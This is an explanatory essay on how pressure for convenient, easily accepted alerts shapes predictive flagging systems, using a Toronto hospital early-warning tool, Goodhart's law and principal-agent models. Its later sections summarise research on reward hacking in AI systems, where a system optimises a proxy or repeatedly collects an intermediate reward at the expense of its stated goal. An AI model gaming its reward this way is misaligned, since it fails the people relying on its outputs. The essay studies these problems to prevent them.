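# How pressure for actionable outputs changes what predictive AI systems flag

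## What flagging systems predict and what makes a flag actionable

A flagging system is software that goes through a large number of cases and selects some for human attention or automatic action. Each selection is called a flag. Hospitals use such systems to find patients who may be getting worse, tax agencies to choose returns for audit, and police forces to decide where to patrol. Most of these systems work by prediction, using a statistical model that learns from past cases which features went along with some outcome and then scores each new case. Following up a flag takes time and money, so the people who pay for a system or work with it tend to prefer flags that are easy to act on. Whether that preference pulls the system away from the deployer's stated goal depends largely on which stage of the process it affects.

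### A hospital alert, from record to flag

CHARTwatch is an early-warning system that monitors the general internal medicine ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The ward has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. The system's stated goal is to identify patients at risk of deterioration early enough for staff to step in. The hospital switched it on in autumn 2020. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process of building it, including the parts that most papers leave out.

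The team took age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs from the ward's electronic records for April 2011 to December 2019, and divided each stay into six-hour windows. For each window, they gave the model the value of each measurement and a variable for whether staff had taken that measurement. Such variables can be informative because worried doctors order more tests. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) explains that clinicians' existing suspicion reaches a model's inputs this way. Convenience also limits the inputs, since a model can only use what the hospital already stores in a form that software can fetch. Earlier versions of CHARTwatch used nurses' notes and medication records, but the team dropped both when testing turned up problems with the database connections. Performance did not suffer.

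The target variable is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, and a label is its value for one past case. Deterioration is gradual and has no timestamp, so the team trained the model on events that have one: death on the ward, or transfer to intensive care, to a small step-up unit for sicker patients, or to palliative care. For the evaluation, they used only intensive care transfer and death in hospital. Every training event except death is a staff decision, so a patient who got worse but recovered without being transferred is labeled negative, while a patient whom a cautious doctor transferred is labeled positive.

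The predicted outcome and the response to an alert can overlap even more closely. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a model used at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, to predict unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. Staff could respond to an alert with a proactive transfer to intensive care. If the records count that transfer as unplanned, the alert can cause the event that makes it appear correct. The model had learned from admissions between 2010 and 2013, nearly all of them before the first alerts, so this problem could only arise when the model was later retrained or re-evaluated. The evaluation avoided it by measuring deaths within 30 days, which were 16% lower, after adjustment, where the alerts were live.

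The Toronto model gives each window a score, and a threshold decides which scores count as high risk. Clinicians had asked for few false alarms and suggested two false alerts for every true one, which is a positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real) of 33%. The team chose a threshold that gave 40% on past data. This was done for the clinicians' convenience, at their request, and the request was reasonable because time spent on a false alarm is taken from another patient's care. In live use, the positive predictive value was 27% on the same set of outcomes.

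Further rules limit which scores trigger an alert on the doctor's phone. After an alert, the system sends no more about that patient for 48 hours. Patients who have just returned from intensive care trigger no alerts for 24 hours, because a critical care team already follows them. In March 2022, after feedback that a few patients were setting off many alerts, the team limited alerts to five per patient. With these rules in place, the system sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients.

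A high-risk alert goes to the ward doctors and the charge nurse, and under the protocol staff then measure the patient's vital signs every four hours. The team measured compliance by counting those measurements over the next 24 hours, which was easy to do from the records. By that count, staff followed the protocol for 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by early 2022. Routine data cannot show whether anyone thought hard about the patient.

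Staff record their response to an alert in the patient's chart, and the next model is trained on those charts. If the response prevents the death or transfer that the alert predicted, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. Pou-Prom and colleagues warned that retraining on such records could create feedback loops and make the model worse.

### Two meanings of "actionable"

Developers often call a good flag "actionable", which can mean two different things. A flag is beneficial to act on when doing so advances the stated goal, and convenient to act on when doing so is inexpensive, quick, easy to justify or likely to be accepted.

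Imagine three alerts on one night shift. Mrs. A's blood pressure has started to fall. A nurse gives her fluids and checks on her every hour, and she steadies, so acting on the alert is easy and helps. Mr. B has been declining slowly for days and needs a senior specialist to come in at 3 a.m. and rethink the diagnosis. This would help him a great deal, but it is expensive, and embarrassing if the specialist finds nothing. Mr. C is already under close observation. Staff accept his alert at once because they already knew about his condition, and his care doesn't change. A hospital that judged its system by the share of alerts staff accept would rate Mr. C's alert above Mr. B's.

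Education practitioners interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2022) used "actionable" in the beneficial sense, for the ability to take helpful actions, such as telling a student that absences may be hurting their class performance. (Predicting well does not guarantee this: under the formal model in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023), the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it.)

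For practical reasons, a project can start by defining actionable alarms as those where intervening would help, and end up labelling them by whether staff intervened. In *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) wanted to label intensive care alarms at the Charité hospital in Berlin as actionable or not, so that later models could learn to reduce the useless ones. They started from the international standard for medical alarms, which counts an alarm as actionable if an intervention within a set time would be expected to prevent or counteract deterioration. But their database held more than 13 million alarms, too many for doctors to judge one by one, so they wrote rules that call an alarm actionable if the records show that staff intervened. The rules leave out interventions that staff document late or poorly, such as repositioning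 a patient, and those they record as free text. An alarm can therefore be labelled nonactionable even when repositioning the patient was the right response, just like an alarm that needed no response.

The meaning of "actionable" has shifted from "staff should act" to "staff acted and recorded it". The two meanings also differ when an alarm that calls for immediate intervention goes unnoticed because of alarm fatigue (the dulling of attention that comes from too many alarms), a possibility that *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* includes in its definition. Staff respond to alarms that matter and also to alarms that are easy to respond to, so a record of what they did reflects both benefit and convenience without separating them.

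Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026) cover both senses in a checklist for choosing clinical problems, in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*. They ask whether an alert leads to a definable action that could plausibly improve the outcome, whether staff would have taken that action anyway, and whether the rate of non-actionable alerts stays below what the unit will tolerate. Their example shows why accuracy is not enough. An alert predicts that a patient who is recovering from septic shock in intensive care, and who looks well, will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. Even if the model is nearly perfect, staff already check him every hour and have no medical grounds for doing more. Vinnakota and colleagues also note that researchers commonly read ignore rates of 70 to 80% as a sign of poor actionability. That will often be correct, but staff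 on an overstretched ward could ignore good alerts at the same rate.

CHARTwatch looks like a case where the two senses coincided. Extra vital-sign checks take little effort. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% of patients before the system to 1.6% with it, and puts the reduction in unanticipated deaths at 26%. The study compared an earlier period with a later one, with the pandemic in between, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, tuning the system to what clinicians would tolerate does not seem to have harmed patients.

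### Accuracy, and how many flags a ward can answer

Studies of predictive models usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as the main measure of performance. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will deteriorate than to a randomly chosen patient who will not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. CHARTwatch reached 0.76 in live use and the Kaiser model 0.82.

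The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, but would put even a patient at extreme risk below the treatment threshold. The AUROC also doesn't account for how much harm different errors cause, so they argue that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

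Staff on a ward experience the system's positive predictive value and its sensitivity, which is the share of real cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate. Every row is for the same model, which has an AUROC of roughly 0.87.

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
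|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 45 | 5 | 15% | 90% |
| Middle | 100 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 60% |
| High | 30 | 15 | 35 | 50% | 30% |

Flagging more patients than staff have time to review can reduce the number who get help. The low threshold misses only five cases, but it flags 300 patients. If the nurses have time to review only 100 of them properly, and take them in no particular order, they will reach about 15 real cases. With the middle threshold, they would reach twice as many for the same effort.

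Van Calster and colleagues set the threshold according to the harm of each kind of error. For a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, doctors often use a threshold of 10%. This means they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, which implies that the benefit of a necessary operation is nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. In general, a threshold of *t* implies a benefit-to-harm ratio of (1 − *t*)/*t*. Van Calster and colleagues accept that limited resources may also play a role. When limited staff time pushes the threshold higher than the harms alone would justify, patients whose risk falls between the two thresholds warrant review but do not get it.

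A limit on the number of flags can make a model miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts death within 30 days for intensive care patients. To catch 90% of deaths, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients. When limited to 10 flags per 100 patients, it caught 52% of deaths, and a little over half of its flags were right. With the same limit, it caught 34% of deaths on records from a different set of hospitals.

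Some teams now make this trade-off openly. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, data scientists show clinicians how each threshold would affect their workload before anyone switches a model on. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustration in which one setting produces about 49 alerts a month and catches 75% of cases, while another produces about 7 and catches 19%. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that staff agree on an alert budget before the model is even trained. A 20-bed unit that scores each patient six times a day produces 120 scores a day, so a limit of two alerts a day means flagging no more than 1.7% of them. A budget like this limits the number of flags but doesn't determine which cases are flagged, so a preference for easy cases can influence the selection unnoticed.

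### Three things people call drift

Strictly speaking, objective drift is a growing gap between what a system is selected or trained to do and its stated goal. People also use "drift" for gaps that do not grow.

One of these is a target mismatch, where the target variable never matched the goal. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses *Y\** for the outcome decision-makers care about and *Y* for its recorded proxy, such as re-arrest for reoffending or the cost of care for medical need. A model can predict *Y* very well and still predict *Y\** poorly, and the usual tests will not reveal this because they compare the model with *Y*. The paper recommends a thought experiment called the oracle test, which involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asking what worries remain. For example, a perfect forecast of intensive care transfers would still miss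 a patient who needed a transfer on a night when the unit had no free bed.

After training, someone can change which scores become flags without changing the model, as the Toronto team did when it silenced alerts after the fifth. Moving from the middle to the high threshold in the table raises the positive predictive value from 30% to 50% and the number of missed patients from 20 to 35. The AUROC stays the same, so anyone who monitors only that figure will miss the change. The change happens in one step, on a known date, and the hospital can reverse it.

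Only drift through retraining happens over time. The model learns from records that its own flags have altered, and the direction of the drift depends on how the response to a flag changes the label. In one example from Yan and colleagues, an alert automatically orders a test and the label is whether someone ordered the test, so the model looks right whatever it flags. In another, an alert leads to treatment that prevents the bad outcome, so a correct alert is recorded as a false positive. Suppose staff in the middle row of the table prevent the bad outcome in 15 of the 30 real cases. The recorded positive predictive value drops from 30% to 15%, and the next version of the model learns that patients like those 15 were safe, even though they were safe because the previous version flagged them.

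Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They class a misaligned target as a validity problem and feedback loops as a reliability problem, and they add that a reliable measure can still be invalid. For example, a model's predictions can stay consistent for years even though it was built to predict the wrong outcome.

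All three gaps affect whether convenience displaces the stated goal, but they need different repairs. A target mismatch calls for a different target variable, and a badly chosen threshold may need little more than a discussion about where to set it. Retraining on altered records is harder to fix because the hospital would have to know what would have happened to each flagged patient without the alert. The Toronto team was still working on that problem two years after CHARTwatch went live.

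## How rewarding convenient flags changes which cases are flagged

Rewarding a predictive system for convenient flags can make it worse at its stated goal. How much worse, if at all, depends on the size of the reward and on what staff would have done with the flags that the convenient ones replace. An invented example with three kinds of case illustrates this.

### Three kinds of case and room for 100 flags

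Suppose a hospital can handle 100 flags a month and has hundreds of cases of each kind to choose from. A case is real if the patient will deteriorate without help. The stated goal is to reach as many real cases as possible, and staff reach a case when the system flags it and they act on the flag.

Type A flags call for a quick treatment that any nurse can give. Of these flags, 30% are real, and staff act on 90%. Type B flags, like Mr. B's, call for a specialist in the middle of the night. Of these, 60% are real, but staff act on only 20%. Type C flags call for a routine check. Of these, only 5% are real, and staff act on 95%. We assume that within each type, staff are equally likely to act on real and false flags.

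| All 100 flags go to | Real cases flagged | Flags acted on | Real cases reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 30 | 90 | 27 |
| Type B | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| Type C | 5 | 95 | 4.75 |

If the hospital rewards the acceptance rate, the share of flags on which staff take the suggested action, the system will pick Type C and staff will reach 4.75 real cases on average. If it ranks by risk alone, it will pick Type B and staff will reach 12. If it ranks by risk multiplied by response rate, it will pick Type A and staff will reach 27. Rewarding acceptance alone therefore gives the worst result of the three, but ignoring it also misses more than half of the real cases that staff could reach with the 100 flags.

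This order would hold even if staff could tell real flags from false ones. They would reach at most 20 cases with Type B flags, because they act on 20 of them, and at least 20 with Type A flags, even if all ten they ignore were real.

A modest reward for acceptance can improve the choice of what to flag. Suppose the system scores each type by its share of real cases plus *w* times its acceptance rate, and flags the type with the highest score. It picks Type B when *w* is below about 0.43, Type A when *w* is between about 0.43 and 5, and Type C when *w* is above 5. Multiplying the two rates also picks Type A. In this example, rewarding acceptance does harm only when acceptance makes up nearly the whole reward.

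Type A's lead over Type B also depends on staff continuing to respond as they do now. If staff acted on 45% of Type B flags, they would reach 27 real cases, the same number as with Type A, and any higher response rate would put Type B ahead. For example, if the hospital put a specialist on night duty and the response rate rose to 50%, Type B flags would reach 30 real cases. A higher response rate could not put Type C ahead, because it has only five real cases to reach. The comparison between Types A and B therefore depends on whether the hospital could change the current 20% response rate. If it stops sending Type B flags, it can no longer learn how staff would respond to them.

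The example also assumes that flags are the scarce resource. Type A takes 90 responses to reach 27 real cases, while Type B takes 20 to reach 12. If time to respond is scarce instead, Type B is the better choice unless each Type B response takes more than twice as long as a Type A response, which it may, since a specialist has to come in from home.

### Adding convenience to the score

Real cases do not fall into three neat types, so it helps to let benefit and convenience vary continuously. Let *G* be how much acting on a case would advance the stated goal, and *C* how convenient acting on it would be. Assume that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume also that they are independent, so that a case's convenience carries no information about its benefit. The deployer rewards the system for

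*R* = *G* + *kC*,

where *k* sets how much convenience counts. The variance of *R* is 1 + *k*², and its covariance with *G* is 1, so the correlation between the reward and the goal is 1/√(1 + *k*²). El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the same formula for any measure that equals the goal plus an independent error.

If the system flags only the cases with the highest *R*, their average *G* is this correlation multiplied by the mean of the same top fraction of a standard normal distribution. For the top 1%, that mean is about 2.67. Cases chosen at random would have an average *G* of 0.

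| Weight on convenience | Correlation of *R* with *G* | Average *G*, top 10% | Average *G*, top 1% | Average *G*, top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 2.67 | 3.37 |
| *k* = 1 | 0.71 | 1.24 | 1.88 | 2.38 |
| *k* = 2 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1.19 | 1.51 |

Giving convenience the same weight as the goal loses 29% of the achievable benefit, and giving it twice the weight loses 55%. With a slight preference for convenience (*k* = 0.1), the loss is about half of one percent.

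The average *G* rises along every row, so harder selection still helps even when convenience counts for twice as much as benefit. This happens because extreme values of a bell curve are rare, so a case with a very high score is much more likely to have a good deal of both benefit and convenience than to have reached that score through convenience alone. On average, a case with score *R* has a *G* of *R*/(1 + *k*²), which rises with *R*. For example, with *k* = 2, cases that score 10 have an average *G* of 2 and an average *C* of 4.

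### Goodhart's law, and a mild case of it

The model is a simple example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

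In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several mechanisms that go by that name. The normal model is an example of what they call regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. They regard this as unavoidable, because any inexact measure will overstate how well the top scorers meet the goal.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of error as the easiest to correct, using Bayes' rule. In the normal model, this means dividing every score by 1 + *k*². That corrects the hospital's estimate of the benefit, but it shrinks all scores by the same factor, so the system flags the same cases as before. To change which cases are flagged, the hospital would need to measure convenience separately and subtract it. It could do that with a known cost, such as the price of a test, but it would be much harder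 with a record of which alerts staff accepted, because acceptance reflects both benefit and convenience.

Selection also weakens the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases. With *k* = 1, the correlation is 0.71 across all cases but only about 0.30 within the top 1%. In this pattern, which Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, the correlation fades towards zero as selection gets stricter, but the goal keeps rising. An evaluator who looked only at flagged patients would find that the score barely predicted who benefited, and might scrap a useful system.

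### When harder selection backfires

Benefit and convenience are probably not independent in most real settings. The hard cases may be the valuable ones, as with Mr. B, or the easy cases may be easy because someone is already dealing with them. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption of earlier work and proved that, for normal distributions, the goal still rises with stricter selection, provided that the goal varies more than the error (*k* < 1 in the notation above).

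If convenient cases tend to be less beneficial, a large weight on convenience can make the flagged cases worse on average than cases chosen at random. Let *r* be the correlation between benefit (*G*) and convenience, and *k* the weight on convenience divided by the weight on benefit. The average *G* of the flagged cases has the same sign as 1 + *kr*, so it is below zero, the average for all cases, when *r* is lower than −1/*k*. With *k* = 2 and *r* = −0.6, the top 1% have an average *G* of about −0.33, and flagging a smaller share lowers it further. This cannot happen when *k* is 1 or less, because a correlation is never below −1. A deployer who worries that easy cases are less valuable therefore has good reason to give convenience less weight than benefit.

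Selection can also fail when *C* has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score equal to the true goal plus an error, with language-model training in mind. One of its theorems assumes that the goal and the error are independent, that the error has a heavy tail and that the goal has a sufficiently lighter one. As the threshold rises, the average goal value of the selected cases then approaches the average for all cases, because nearly every top score comes from a huge error. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value of the selected cases grows without bound instead.

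A designer can easily build a heavy tail into a flagging system by accident. A hospital might, for example, score convenience as the number of flags staff can close per hour. Most flags take 20 or 30 minutes, so they score 2 or 3, but a few need only one click and score several hundred because the score divides by a time close to zero. Those few will fill the top of the list however little they help. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this problem, so the hospital could cap the convenience score. They also warn that a cap does harm where the extremes are real, as with a trading system that must account for huge losses, which is a reason for the hospital not to cap its measure of how much a flag helps.

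El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted an example in which the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's, so the measure tracks the goal almost perfectly across all cases. When the error follows a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), selecting harder on the measure first raises the average goal among the selected cases, then lowers it sharply, and finally returns it to where it would be with no selection. With an exponential error, which has a lighter tail, the average goal levels off and stays there.

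The fall happens because a large power-law error tends to exceed the size needed by a lot. A worthless case needs a larger error than a valuable one to clear the threshold, and the larger the error it needs, the further past the threshold it lands on average. So among cases that clear a very high threshold, the worthless ones tend to score higher.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough limit from this. If the correlation between measure and goal is *ρ*, selecting a smaller share than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14%. The 20-bed unit that can flag only 1.7% of its scores would need a correlation of nearly 0.9999, and no clinical proxy comes close to that. But the limit is for heavy-tailed errors. With normally distributed errors, the unit could flag as small a share as it liked without selection becoming counterproductive.

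Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that selecting for high scores finds valuable cases if the error depends on a case's true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only cases of middling value have any error. That error is normally distributed, yet the highest scores all come from middling cases rather than the most valuable ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse example, in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the true value is smallest. Selecting harder for high scores then drives the true value down to its minimum. On a ward, this would correspond to a system in which the easiest flags to accept are about patients who need nothing.

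These theorems describe what happens as selection becomes extreme, and none of the papers measured the convenience of real flags. A hospital that flags one case in 50 may be far from that extreme. It can check whether a few very convenient kinds of case dominate its highest scores.

### Measured and unmeasured work

The pressure for convenient flags comes from the people who choose a predictive model's target, pay the vendor or decide which version to keep, not from the model itself. Management theorists and economists had analysed this kind of pressure long before anyone applied their analysis to AI.

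Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* collected cases in which organisations reward one behaviour and hope for another. In one, an insurance company wanted staff to pay claims accurately and judged accuracy partly by complaints. Customers complained when they got too little and kept quiet when they got too much. Checking a doubtful claim also took time, and the company wanted claims paid within two days. The staff learned to pay when in doubt. Kerr argued from examples and gave no way to predict how large the distortion will be.

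*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) turned the idea into a model in which an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, pay affects how workers divide their attention between tasks as well as rewarding their effort, so the right bonus for one task depends on how well the employer can measure the others.

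Their starkest result concerns a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and courteous. The model makes three assumptions that matter:

- The contractor has a single pool of attention, and more for one task means less for the other.
- The unmeasured care is essential, so that the job is worth nothing without it.
- The contractor will do some work for a flat fee, since a certain amount of work is pleasant.

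Under these assumptions, the best contract among those that pay a fixed sum plus a share of measured performance has no bonus, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the contractor's attention to punctuality.

A vendor that a hospital pays per accepted alert can work on making alerts easier to accept or on finding patients whom nobody suspects, but the hospital can count only the acceptances. If the hospital is buying the system mainly to find those patients, a flat licence fee may work better. The case for a flat fee is weaker if finding them is only a secondary benefit, or if the vendor would do nothing without a bonus.

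Rewarding the measured task can also be right. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus, the numerator is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and *C*₂₂ is the same effect within the unmeasured task. When the tasks compete for time, *C*₁₂ is positive and the best bonus falls, sometimes below zero. When doing one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the best bonus rises. Clearer explanations on each alert might be an example, because they would raise the acceptance rate and also help staff recognise the hard cases.

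Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The equivalent for flags would be to reserve some of the 100 places for Type B cases and judge those by something other than acceptance.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an evaluation covers only some of the qualities people want, that the system has limited resources to divide among all those qualities, and that its behaviour responds at least partly to the evaluation. They prove that qualities outside the evaluation never get more than their ideal share of resources and usually get less. Their distortion index divides the weight a quality receives in practice by the weight it should receive, and the index takes its lowest value for every quality outside the evaluation. They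 present this distortion as inevitable, but their model also assumes that effort on one quality never improves another, which excludes the complementary tasks for which Holmstrom and Milgrom found a bonus most useful.

### Goals left out of the objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who values several qualities and a machine that optimises only some of them. All the qualities draw on one limited resource, and more of any quality is always better. If the machine settles on a final state, every quality omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because the machine could trade anything above that level for more of a quality its objective includes.

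The total result isn't necessarily bad, since the gains may outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total becomes arbitrarily bad under two further conditions. The omitted qualities must be able to fall far enough, and unlimited gains in one quality must never make up for unlimited losses in another. In their simulated example, the total value of a content platform depends on advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these four they put into the objective, total value rose at first and later fell below its starting level.

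Flagging fits the assumption about shared resources well, because a place on the list that goes to a Type C case cannot go to a Type B case. It fits the conclusion about unlimited harm less well, because a system that can only choose among existing patients can do no worse than flag only people who need nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models far more powerful systems. In its model, a fixed, imperfect objective leads to catastrophe only when the system is extremely capable, and limiting that capability by the right amount gives good results. The nearest equivalent for a hospital is to select patients less strictly by a score it does not fully trust.

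Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to revise the objective as its effects appear. In their theory, this lets people gain value even from an incomplete objective. A hospital could do this by checking every few months which kinds of patient are no longer flagged.

Slow revision may not be enough if the system can collect the wrong reward over and over. In the normal model, a small weight on convenience does little harm, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small error in the reward can do great harm when a system acts repeatedly. In its example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward *M*, followed by a long wait before the next chance. The system is also mistakenly given *M*/20 for each step it spends at a stepping stone on the way. The best policy under this reward is to stay on the stepping stone forever, since *M*/20 at every step adds up to more than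 an occasional *M*.

Acceptance is one such intermediate step, because staff have to act on an alert before it can help anyone. A system given a small reward for each acceptance could keep flagging the same case if staff readily accepted its alerts. CHARTwatch's limits on repeat alerts would prevent most of this.

### Changing the measure without changing the care

So far, the system has chosen among cases whose benefit and convenience were already fixed. People can also change the acceptance rate directly. Manheim and Garrabrant call it causal Goodhart when an intervention breaks the link between a measure and its goal. Their example is a teacher who alters test scores, which raises the scores without the students learning more. A hospital would similarly break the link between acceptance and benefit if it made "accept" the default button on every alert.

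Adversarial Goodhart refers to cases where other people have their own aims and respond to the measure. A vendor might learn which consultants accept every alert and send more alerts to their patients. Nurses whose managers watch the acceptance rate might click "accept" to clear the screen and then carry on as before. In the three-type example, those clicks alone could raise Type B's recorded response rate from 20% to 100% while staff still reached only 12 real cases.

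## Choosing a target from the data an organisation already has

Someone has to choose what a model will predict before anyone can reward its flags. Databases rarely record the stated goal. They have no column for whether a patient needs extra care or a borrower is creditworthy, so developers look for a recorded quantity to predict instead, usually in data the organisation already holds.

Turning a goal into a column of data takes several decisions. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender using missed loan payments to represent creditworthiness. The lender then has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default, as Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*. It can label each past customer only after making both choices. A tax agency similarly has to choose between predicting whether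 a return is wrong and predicting how much money is missing.

A target can be convenient because the organisation already has the data, because a model predicts it well or because colleagues easily understand it. The resulting flags aren't necessarily easy to act on. A badly chosen target can send staff to cases that don't need them, and those cases can just as easily be difficult as simple.

### What counts as a good lead

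CarCorp (a pseudonym) sells American car dealers the details of people who want a car loan but have poor or limited credit histories. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of these "leads" so that dealers would keep paying for them, and described the aim as giving customers "actionable leads". *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how the company tried to turn this aim into something a model could predict. One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 working in the parent company's data science team.

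| What a good lead meant | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Someone who brings the dealer business | The business team narrowed this to whether the person could get finance |
| Someone who can get finance | Dealers had different approval rules |
| Someone whom a particular dealer would finance | Few dealers shared their decisions with the company |
| Someone with a high credit score | The company had scores for about 10% of leads, and only as ranges that overlapped |
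| Someone with a score above 500 | The model did little better than a coin toss for people near 500 |

The figure of 500 came from market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth. Using it meant the team didn't have to reconcile most of the overlapping ranges, but many people were in the range 476 to 525, so their scores could be above or below 500. The team could not get exact scores because the law required each person's consent. Free tax data by postal area did not help. The team considered buying data from a credit bureau but decided against it because they could not tell whether it would help without buying it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

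Each change was a sensible response to a practical problem, but the last target was quite different from the first. It would have excluded everyone with a credit score below 500, even though dealers might have financed some of them in the past. By the end, a business analyst was attributing the failure to the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, without mentioning what made a lead good.

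Missing data drove most of these changes, and the wish for actionable leads mattered mainly at the start. Predicting which dealer would finance a person amounts to predicting which dealer would accept them. That was close to CarCorp's real goal, since it wanted to keep its dealers, but it was less clearly good for borrowers. Passi and Barocas note that matching people to dealers by past decisions could give more people a chance of a loan but would also repeat any bias in those decisions. The 500 threshold might have led dealers to consider people they would previously have passed over, but it would also have shut out everyone below it.

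### Flexible about validity, strict about accuracy

CarCorp is one company, but data scientists elsewhere describe similar compromises. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 of them, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen targets in past projects. The interviewees balanced five criteria:

- validity, meaning whether the target captures what they want to measure
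- predictive performance
- simplicity
- portability, meaning how easily the target transfers to another place or institution
- the resources needed to build and maintain it

When a target failed on one of these, they tried to fix it. Some reused a target from an earlier project. Others combined several outcomes. For example, one measured students' "work ethic" as the gap between their school grades and the grades their test scores predicted. One refined a definition of animal diseases with a vet over 20 to 30 rounds and accepted that about 10% of cases would still be mislabelled.

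The interviewees were often willing to compromise on validity, but several set firm minimums for predictive performance. One used an AUROC of 0.7 as the threshold for going ahead with a project. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance can be summarised in a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with a cardiovascular outcome. This was hard to predict, so the participant switched to a measure of kidney function. The new outcome was easier to predict partly because some of the model's inputs were kidney measurements closely related to its definition. The project was meant to demonstrate a prediction method, and the participant said this problem would have mattered more in a clinic.

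An invented example shows when switching to a more predictable target helps. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with target A, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the stated goal. If the scores are related to the goal only through the target, and all the relationships are linear, their correlation with the goal is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Target B is much easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.8, but its own correlation with the goal is only 0.5. Switching to B makes the system slightly worse, because the scores' correlation with the goal falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, even though reported performance rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the model could manage only 0.3 on target A, its scores' correlation with the goal would be 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and switching to B would be an improvement. Predictability is therefore a reasonable consideration, and a team can measure it from its own data, but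 the team usually has to guess how strongly each target correlates with the goal.

Colleagues' reactions can also determine which target is chosen. Another participant built a measure of student engagement from several outcomes and thought it more valid than any single one. Software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new product features, so the participant went back to a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data". The engineers and managers clearly preferred results that were comfortable to accept, though it was fair of them to ask what the combined score measured.

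Guerdan and colleagues call the loosening of a standard over successive revisions "standard erosion", and found signs of it in several projects. They propose that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they start. They are more sceptical about making teams commit to a target before training any model, because developers often have to work with their data to learn what it can support.

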